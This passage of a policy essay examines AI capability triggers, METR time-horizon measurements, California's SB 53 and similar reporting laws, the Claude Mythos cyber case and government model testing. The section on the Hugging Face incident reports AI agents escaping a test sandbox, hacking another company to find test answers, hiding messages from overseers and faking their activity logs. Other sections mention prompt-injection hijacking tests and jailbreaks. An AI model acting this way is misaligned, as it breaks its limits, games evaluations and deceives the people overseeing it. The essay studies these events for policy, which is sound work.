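One agency both monitors the Thames and maintains the plan. For AI, companies write the thresholds, outside evaluators make many of the measurements, and legislatures control the binding measures, so a score can cross a threshold without any government having to act.

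### If-then commitments and what became of them

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2024) describes commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays. Karnofsky wrote that even the most powerful models could not yet pose catastrophic risks, and he presented the commitments as a way to prepare without slowing the technology unnecessarily. A developer who thinks capability X is decades away loses little by agreeing to them. In a second paper that December, he considered which capabilities could serve as tripwires.

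Leading developers had already built this structure into their safety frameworks, and models soon approached some of the thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger security and safeguards for a model that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic applied those protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had this capability. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risks with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and over cyber risks with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

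Companies also rewrote their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to unilaterally stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models.

Commitments survived best when a company could meet them by adding safeguards and still release its product. Companies found it harder to keep promises that might have made them stop while their competitors continued. A government could remove some of this competitive pressure by applying the same trigger to every developer in its market, although it would still worry about developers abroad.

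*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, argues that AI companies should act as if they had written their commitments years ago. Someone in 2020 might have promised to pause if an AI system showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour, so the post concludes that companies should pause. The example shows how easily people get used to signs that once alarmed them. But a single odd test result could meet such a loose condition, and a government that wrote it into law in 2020 might have halted development over fairly weak models.

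### How early a trigger has to be

A trigger also has to leave time for the response. Suppose a capability measure doubles every *d* months and a government needs *L* months to act. The measure will double *L/d* times while the government is acting, so the government must set the trigger at 2^(−L/d) times the danger level. If the measure doubles every four months, a 12-month response allows three doublings, so the trigger must be at one eighth of the danger level. A 24-month response allows six, so the trigger must be at one sixty-fourth.

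The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert would need to complete tasks at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported different doubling times depending on the starting year, and the table shows where the trigger would fall under each.

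| Period | Doubling time | Trigger for a 12-month response | Trigger for a 24-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 1/3.6 of the danger level | 1/13 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1/7 | 1/48 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1/17 | About 1/300 |

For a two-year response, the choice of period moves the trigger by a factor of more than 20.

The pace of AI progress can also change after legislators have set the trigger. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US think tank IAPS, cites a UK government assessment that AI cyber capabilities are doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. A trigger set at one eighth of the danger level, three doublings away, would have given 24 months' warning at the old pace but would give only 12 at the new one.

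Suppose, for illustration, that a government put the danger level at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. If time horizons doubled every four months, a response that takes 12 months would need a trigger at 20 hours, and one that takes 24 months would need it at two and a half hours.

A trigger set at a task-completion time horizon of either 20 hours or two and a half hours would cause trouble. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so officials could not tell with confidence when a model had reached 20 hours. They could measure two and a half hours, but models passed that point in 2025, when many people would have thought a two-year programme of binding limits premature.

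Even the date of the earlier trigger would have depended on the version of the test. METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 138 minutes, just under the two-and-a-half-hour trigger, and later revised it to 214 minutes using more tasks. Under the first estimate, the trigger would not have been met until METR published its result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, three months after its result for GPT-5. A law would need to specify which version counts and whether a revision applies to models already on sale.

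### Why capability is harder to measure than the sea

A tide gauge records the height of the water in metres, and a metre will be the same length in 2100 as it was in 2012. Engineers do have to estimate the one-in-a-thousand-year water level for the Thames threshold, but they base the estimate on long records of the water level itself.

AI capability has no comparable unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every available measure is related to capability but not identical with it, and that none works like a temperature scale, where each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. The time horizon has this problem too, even though it is measured in hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time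 horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trigger formula assumes steady doubling, so a government that applied it between two and 30 minutes would get the timing wrong.

METR's estimates of AI time horizons are less certain than its estimate of how fast they are growing. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the results depend on METR's estimates of human working time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, an error that large would make a trigger based on time horizons fire almost five months early or late.

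Uncertainty about a single model can be much larger. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to over 14 months of progress at the same pace. The trend can also move quickly. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

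Tests may also measure the wrong kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress if task length doubles every four months.

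Naam's comparison is a strong objection to using time horizons to predict when AI will replace office workers, whose tasks are messy and depend on other people. The objection is weaker for hacking, where an attack either works or fails and a model can check its own progress. Epoch AI found that AI progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are also easy to check. A government would therefore do better with a separate signpost for each danger than with one general score.

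A trigger also depends on someone taking the measurement. METR says its evaluations take at least one to two weeks and that it does not measure every leading model. Its public list leaves out models that companies use only internally, and those models matter most for a trigger based on AI speeding up AI research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that question from inside a company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A legislature could hardly impose binding limits on an industry based on a result that neither the public nor a court could inspect. Confidential reporting to a government body would solve part of this problem.

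### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software through Project Glasswing. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, in a field where performance was already rising rapidly.

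Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index to estimate the size of the jump. Most test exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

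A jump like this shortens the warning a trigger gives. Suppose a government had set a trigger to give it 12 months, and a new model reached the trigger by jumping seven months ahead. If later models stayed that far ahead, the government would have five months left. A jump at the top of Epoch AI's range would leave none. If capabilities double every four months, a trigger set at 1/8 of the danger level normally gives 12 months' warning. To still have 12 months after a seven-month jump, the government would have to set the trigger at about 1/27 of the danger level.

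The case also shows that the choice of signpost matters a lot. A trigger based on exploit development would probably have given a clear answer, but one based on finding new flaws would not. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so the organisations may have found more flaws partly because they searched harder. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

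A test of the wrong version could have missed the jump. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version Glasswing participants received was much stronger. The result METR added to its public list in May, a month after the announcement, was for the early version.

Some security specialists thought policymakers were reacting late to an old development. One researcher with early access to Mythos said AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years" (Insurance Journal, *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026). Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, was evenly split on that question, but argued that the right response depends on what the model can do and where the trend is going, not on how far it is ahead of other models. This favours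 triggers, because if governments had set one in 2025 for AI's ability to find software flaws, they might have started preparing before an announcement caught their attention.

A jump in capability at one company does not spread to everyone at once. IAPS reports an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones, which gives defenders some time if the main danger is the spread of freely available models. Competitors at the frontier can catch up faster. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. A trigger that restricted only the first company to reach a threshold would soon have had little effect.

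### Shortening the response

Governments can also gain time by responding faster. If legislators pass a law in advance and leave only an official order and an inspection for later, the response might take three months instead of 24. With capabilities doubling every four months, the trigger could then be set at about three fifths of the danger level instead of one sixty-fourth. Allowing another seven months for jumps in capabilities lowers these thresholds to about one sixth and 1/215. A trigger at one sixth would restrict far fewer harmless models and be easier to defend politically.

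Governments could also use two triggers, an early one to start cheap preparation, such as drafting rules and hiring inspectors, and a later one to bring the binding limit into force. A false alarm at the first stage would then cost little. Because the error margins are wide, the second trigger could follow the approach Anthropic took with Claude Opus 4 and apply unless the developer can show that its model is below the threshold. This would give developers a reason to produce better evidence, but it could also hold back safe models if there is no good test.

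Whoever sets the triggers will need to recalculate them often. The Thames reviews came five years apart, long enough for a measure that doubles every four months to grow more than 32,000-fold. A law could fix the amount of warning the government needs and require an agency to update the trigger every few months from the latest measurements. This would give the agency power over when limits begin, so legislators would have to decide how far it could move the trigger without a new vote.

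## What reporting and registration laws have revealed

A government can act on a trigger only if someone reports that a model has reached it. In the United States, the states have led in requiring such reports. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counts nearly 1,200 state bills on AI, of which 150 have become law. Laws in California, New York and Illinois address catastrophic risks from frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect first, in January 2026, so it has the longest record.

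### What the laws require

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. Its main duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a large developer must:

- **Publish a safety framework and follow it.** The framework covers ten topics, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally.
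- **Publish a report with each new frontier model.** The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
- **Send confidential summaries to the state.** Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses, the Office of Emergency Services receives a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
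- **Report critical safety incidents.** The company has 15 days from discovering an incident. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but their model reports need only basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

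Each company writes its own framework and must then follow it by law. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. This maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

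The table compares SB 53 with five other sets of rules.

| Rules | Who is covered | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Published frameworks and model reports; confidential summaries; incident reports within 15 days or 24 hours | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10^26 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours and a new oversight office | Takes effect January 2027 |
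| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of models above 10^26 | Similar to California's, plus a yearly outside audit | Takes effect January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign; the safety chapter concerns models above 10^25 | Frameworks and model reports for the EU's AI Office; incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Voluntary guide to binding duties in the AI Act |
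| US Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 and owners of large computing clusters | Quarterly notice of plans, then answers on security and safety tests | Never took effect |
| China's registration rules | Public services that can influence public opinion | Filing of algorithms; security assessment of generative services | In force since 2022 and 2023 |

The three state laws are deliberately similar. According to KPMG, New York's legislators negotiated changes to the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the remaining differences minor but meaningful. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares all three laws, argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

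Illinois differs most in requiring audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will check whether a company has complied with its own framework, and that New York dropped a similar requirement during negotiations. Such an audit can catch a broken promise, but a company that promised little could pass easily. The audit duty begins in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). By then, California will have had two years of disclosure without a compulsory independent check.

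The Commerce Department's proposal would have produced the earliest information. Companies would have told the department each quarter whether they planned, within the next six months, to train a model above 10^26 operations or acquire a large computing cluster. The department could then have asked about cybersecurity, who held the model's weights and the results of safety tests. A cluster would have counted if its machines had fast enough connections and could perform 10^20 operations a second, enough in theory to reach 10^26 in about 12 days. SB 53, by contrast, requires no public report on a model until the day the company releases it.

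China's system is closer to licensing. Since 2022, companies with recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. A 2023 regulation added a security assessment for chatbots and other generative services, and in practice the regulator must accept a company's filing before the company can offer the service to the public. The regulator had accepted 302 generative services by the end of 2024. Because it can block launches as well as collect information, China's experience is poor evidence of how burdensome a simple registry would be. The rules also focus on what services show the public, so they could miss an accident during a company's internal tests.

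### What companies have published

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks that developers had published before SB 53, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or named a capability at which it would pause development. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have improved considerably by adopting practices already in use.

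SB 53 does not require companies to fill these gaps, since it specifies which topics a framework must address but leaves the substance to the company. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) objects that developers must describe their precautions but need not prove that they work. *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, also from Stanford Law School, rates the law from 0 to 3 on each of ten principles, for a total of 11 out of 30. The total understates the law's value as a source of information, because several of the principles concern binding limits or subjects such as intellectual property. The law's rating on transparency itself is 2 out of 3.

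Companies now have a legal duty to follow their frameworks, so outsiders can accuse a company of breaking the law when it departs from its own. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, which Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes as designed to align with the three state laws. OpenAI committed to assessing every new model for risks of cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to giving it a tier from one to three for each. The tier would determine the safeguards.

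The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, then found no tiers in OpenAI's reports on three releases between June and September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, but the Midas Project says that framework does not include loss of control. If a court found a violation in each release, the penalties could total up to $3 million.

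Supporters of transparency duties expected them to work roughly this way. A company made a specific promise, and a small organisation with no access to the company's systems could check whether the promised documents existed. But such a law could also discourage specific promises. OpenAI would have been harder to accuse if its framework had promised only to "consider" the four risks, so a cautious lawyer may recommend that wording in future frameworks.

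Published documents can also be more reassuring than the evidence behind them. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section*, which assessed one part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards. It was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

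SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. This preserves evidence for a later investigation but does not help a legislator who needs to know today whether a developer's assurances are sound. METR's review suggests that an outside evaluator with access to the unredacted evidence can help determine this, although SB 53 lets the developer decide whether to grant that access.

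### What the state receives in confidence

The public knows far less about the confidential reports. The California Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a state portal that accepts incident reports from developers and the public, as well as summaries of risk from internal use. SB 53 exempts both kinds of document from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office will summarize incidents each year, but Johnson (2025) notes that the summaries will not identify the models involved.

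Even legislators cannot easily tell which reports have been submitted. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. The statute allows the attorney general and the emergency office to pass incident reports to the legislature but does not require it. A committee deciding whether to tighten the law may therefore have to wait for the annual summary.

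*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published in November, treats SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma, built on the "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani and colleagues recommended. The study sets out decisions California still has to make, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It also recommends strengthening the state's evaluation capacity and making sure developers report enough about serious incidents. Since the study was completed, one author has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic.

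On this account, much of the value of SB 53's first year depends on institutions that California is still building. That is a reasonable defence of a new law, but it weakens the claim that reporting duties produce useful information quickly. The legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, and the first official summary of incidents comes at least 15 months later. At the pace IAPS cites, cyber capabilities would double almost four times in that time.

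### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known test of SB 53 came in July 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". The models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and searched for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days.

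According to the state, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At the August hearing, a deputy director of the emergency office said the incident "did not meet the threshold". The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the table compares the July incident with each.

| What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident | The July incident |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this causes death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury |
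| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No reported harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

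The incident, the first major case, fits the ordinary meaning of "loss of control". It fell outside SB 53's definition because the legislature wrote that definition for disasters, and this was a near miss in which nobody was hurt.

The clause on deception is less clear-cut. Mission Local reports that METR's investigation found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. The test measured hacking ability and was not designed to elicit deception, so the exemption for tests does not obviously apply. The dispute would be over whether the behaviour showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company could argue that an attack on one website is far from a catastrophe, and a regulator could answer that the clause is meant to cover agents able to hide their activity from the company running them. Developers have 15 days to file a report,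 so they need a definition they can apply without settling that dispute first.

The injury requirement also applies to stolen models. San Francisco Public Press summed up the final text on hacking as "no harm, no need to report". If a foreign government copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was injured, the theft would not meet the first definition. Yet this is one of the events a national government would most want to hear about, since nobody can undo it and the injuries might come much later.

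A wider definition might have made the news public slightly earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. A 15-day deadline counted from that alert would have ended on July 12, nine days before OpenAI told the public. But the deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, and staff who saw no reason to stop the test might not have thought they had discovered one. Legislators could require companies to report specific events, such as a model reaching the internet without permission, whether or not the company considers them serious.

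### Whether any decision changed

After the incident, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans, which LAist describes as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies' recommendations, which were to include wider incident reporting, were due November 16 (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). OpenAI itself asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

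None of these decisions began with a report that SB 53 required, since OpenAI had disclosed the incident voluntarily. Information about AI did change policy within weeks in 2026, which supports the general case for gathering it. The evidence for the legal duties is much weaker. OpenAI may have been more open because it expected officials to ask questions, but it would also have been hard to keep an intrusion into another company's systems secret for long.

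Voluntary disclosure left large gaps. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate, and their report supplied many of the details that are now public. But they could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards worked or how it responded. Mission Local reports that members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records, with little success. Reuters later connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

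A reporting duty that covered these events would have given the state a right to information that OpenAI could otherwise withhold. It would not have guaranteed complete information, because a developer could still miss an incident or understate its severity. The attorney general's investigation may show how much more a public body can learn than investigators who depend on the company's permission.

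The incident also produced evidence about the law itself, which early measures need too. Within eight months of SB 53 taking effect, officials, legislators and the company all learned from an attack with no reported injuries that the law's definition of an incident was too narrow. For supporters of early, correctable rules, this is the best evidence from the law's first year, provided that the legislature now corrects the definition.

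The EU's rules might have produced a different result. The Code of Practice counts a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident even if no one is injured, with a first report due within five days. Developers could still dispute whether the duty applies to a model they have not yet put on the European market.

### Employees as a second source

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to the employee who reported the problem, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that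 it would have dismissed the person anyway.

These rules are weak because they mainly protect staff who work on catastrophic risks. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer on a product team who discovered agents exchanging hidden messages might not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but under the state's interpretation, the Hugging Face incident involved no failure to report. Extending the protection to every employee would cost companies little and matter most in cases like this one, where the danger is real but the reporting duty does not apply.

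The whistleblower rules cover more models than the rest of SB 53. They protect warnings about catastrophic risk from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, regardless of how much computation was used to train it. The duties to report incidents and publish model reports apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### Models below the threshold

That limit mattered sooner than many legislators expected. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 training operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

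SB 53 would still partly apply to a company like Anthropic, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. The company would still need a framework and could not lawfully make misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk from its frontier models. For models below the threshold, the law would not require model reports and would only encourage incident reports. A developer whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under the law, even if one of those models was the most capable in the world.

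The result depends on which computation each law includes. SB 53 includes the original training run and all later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations to pretrain a model and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold. If the company later uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning to make an improved version, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is a frontier model. Kaplan's statement shows how many Claude models are outside SB 53 only if Anthropic counts operations in the same way.

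The EU's AI Act also counts computation used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53 does not mention. If the company in the example had used 3 × 10^25 operations to produce such data, its first model would have reached 1.2 × 10^26 by the European count but stayed below California's threshold of 10^26 on a narrow reading of SB 53. The difference hardly matters in Europe, because the EU's threshold is ten times lower and the model would exceed it anyway.

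Third Way points out that the European Commission can also designate a less heavily trained model because of its capabilities. California has no such power. Starting by January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and the legislature must pass any change. New York and Illinois chose the same threshold as California, so all three could miss the same models.

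Lower thresholds would help only for a time. DeepSeek-R1 was already trained with less than half the compute set by the EU's threshold. Bengio and colleagues project that in 2030, a model equivalent to one trained with 10^26 operations today would need between 10^24 and 10^25, so it would fall below the EU's threshold too.

Outsiders also cannot check whether a model is covered, because SB 53 does not require companies to publish training compute. When a model report is missing, a watchdog may not know whether the company broke the law or the model was below the threshold. In the OpenAI dispute, a court would need the training compute for each of the three releases. Requiring companies to state whether a model exceeds 10^26 operations would solve this problem with almost no extra work, and would reveal less than the exact figure.

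The other approach is to regulate the company. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes rules for the large businesses that develop the most powerful models, as US law already does in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. SB 53 partly takes this approach through its revenue test. If California removed the compute threshold for companies that already count as large frontier developers, they would have to release a report with each new general-purpose model. This would probably add paperwork for harmless small models, which the legislature could limit by exempting models much weaker than the company's best. The law would still not cover a small company with an unusually capable model, and the Commission's power to designate individual models works better for that case.

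### Aviation and toxic chemicals

Other industries have decades of experience with reporting. Two American systems are especially relevant because researchers and regulators know a good deal about why they worked.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn those of other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, and in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

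The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong, and NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons with others who could make the same mistake. The FAA normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but accidents and crimes do not qualify. This gives people a personal reason to report near misses.

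SB 53 has few of these features. Its definitions leave out most near misses, it does not protect companies from penalties in return for reporting, and it does not require the state to warn other developers. If the other developers had heard in June that OpenAI's agents were moving through its network, they could have checked their own test environments weeks earlier.

The aviation system would not work if copied exactly, because it depends on anonymity among hundreds of thousands of people, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. Competitors could often guess which company had an incident even without names, so California's anonymised summaries may have to be vague to stay anonymous. Waiving penalties is also harder to justify for a rich company than for a pilot who made a mistake. A version that protected individual engineers and shared detailed warnings only with other developers'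 security teams would keep more of what made the aviation system useful.

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Each year, factories report how many pounds of each listed chemical they released, and the government publishes the figures for each factory. The law relies on this publicity and does not limit the releases.

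*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later reduced their emissions more than others in their industries. Disclosure alone seems to have changed behaviour, as the climate judges thought it had for greenhouse gases.

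The inventory worked because a pound of benzene from one factory is comparable with a pound from another. Safety frameworks have no common unit, since each developer defines its own risk tiers and chooses its own tests, so an investor cannot rank companies by reading their frameworks. Developers could report some comparable facts, such as how often a model under test reached the internet without permission, how long staff took to stop it, and whether it entered anyone else's systems. A government would learn more about how well developers control their models from these facts than from a general description of company policy. A requirement to report facts would also be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge.

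The numbers companies report also need checking. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reported releases with readings from government air monitors and found that, for some chemicals, the readings did not show the large reductions companies had reported. A count of AI incidents would be even easier to get wrong, because a company with poor monitoring would detect few incidents and look safer than a careful competitor. To interpret a company's count, officials would need to know how closely it monitors its models.

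## What government testing of models can tell policymakers

A government that doubts a company's figures about a model can run its own tests. Britain and the United States set up public bodies for this in 2023, now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions that have since set up similar bodies.

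### How the two institutes test a model

Both institutes need developers' consent to access unreleased models. CAISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. This lets evaluators measure what a model can do rather than how often it refuses. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests are done in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

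CAISI needs nobody's permission to test an open-weight model, because it can download the weights and run them on its own servers.

The institutes use several kinds of test:

- **Capture-the-flag challenges.** The model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.
- **Cyber ranges.** The model attacks a simulated network, where it has to chain dozens of steps together.
- **Safeguard tests.** Evaluators make harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, and record how often the model complies.
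- **Hijacking tests.** Evaluators hide an attacker's instructions in an email, calendar event or document, and check whether an AI agent follows them.

Both institutes publish some of their results, but developers have no legal duty to act on them. NIST describes the agreements as a way of "driving voluntary product improvements".

### Three cases from 2026

Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute found that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that the institute thinks would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best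 model averaged 16. It failed a second test, Cooling Tower, which simulates the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of that test, so the institute learned little about its ability to attack the equipment.

The US government changed course that spring. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) attributes the change largely to Anthropic's announcement that it was limiting the model's release because of its hacking ability. The British test gave officials an independent check on that announcement, but there is little sign that the test prompted the change.

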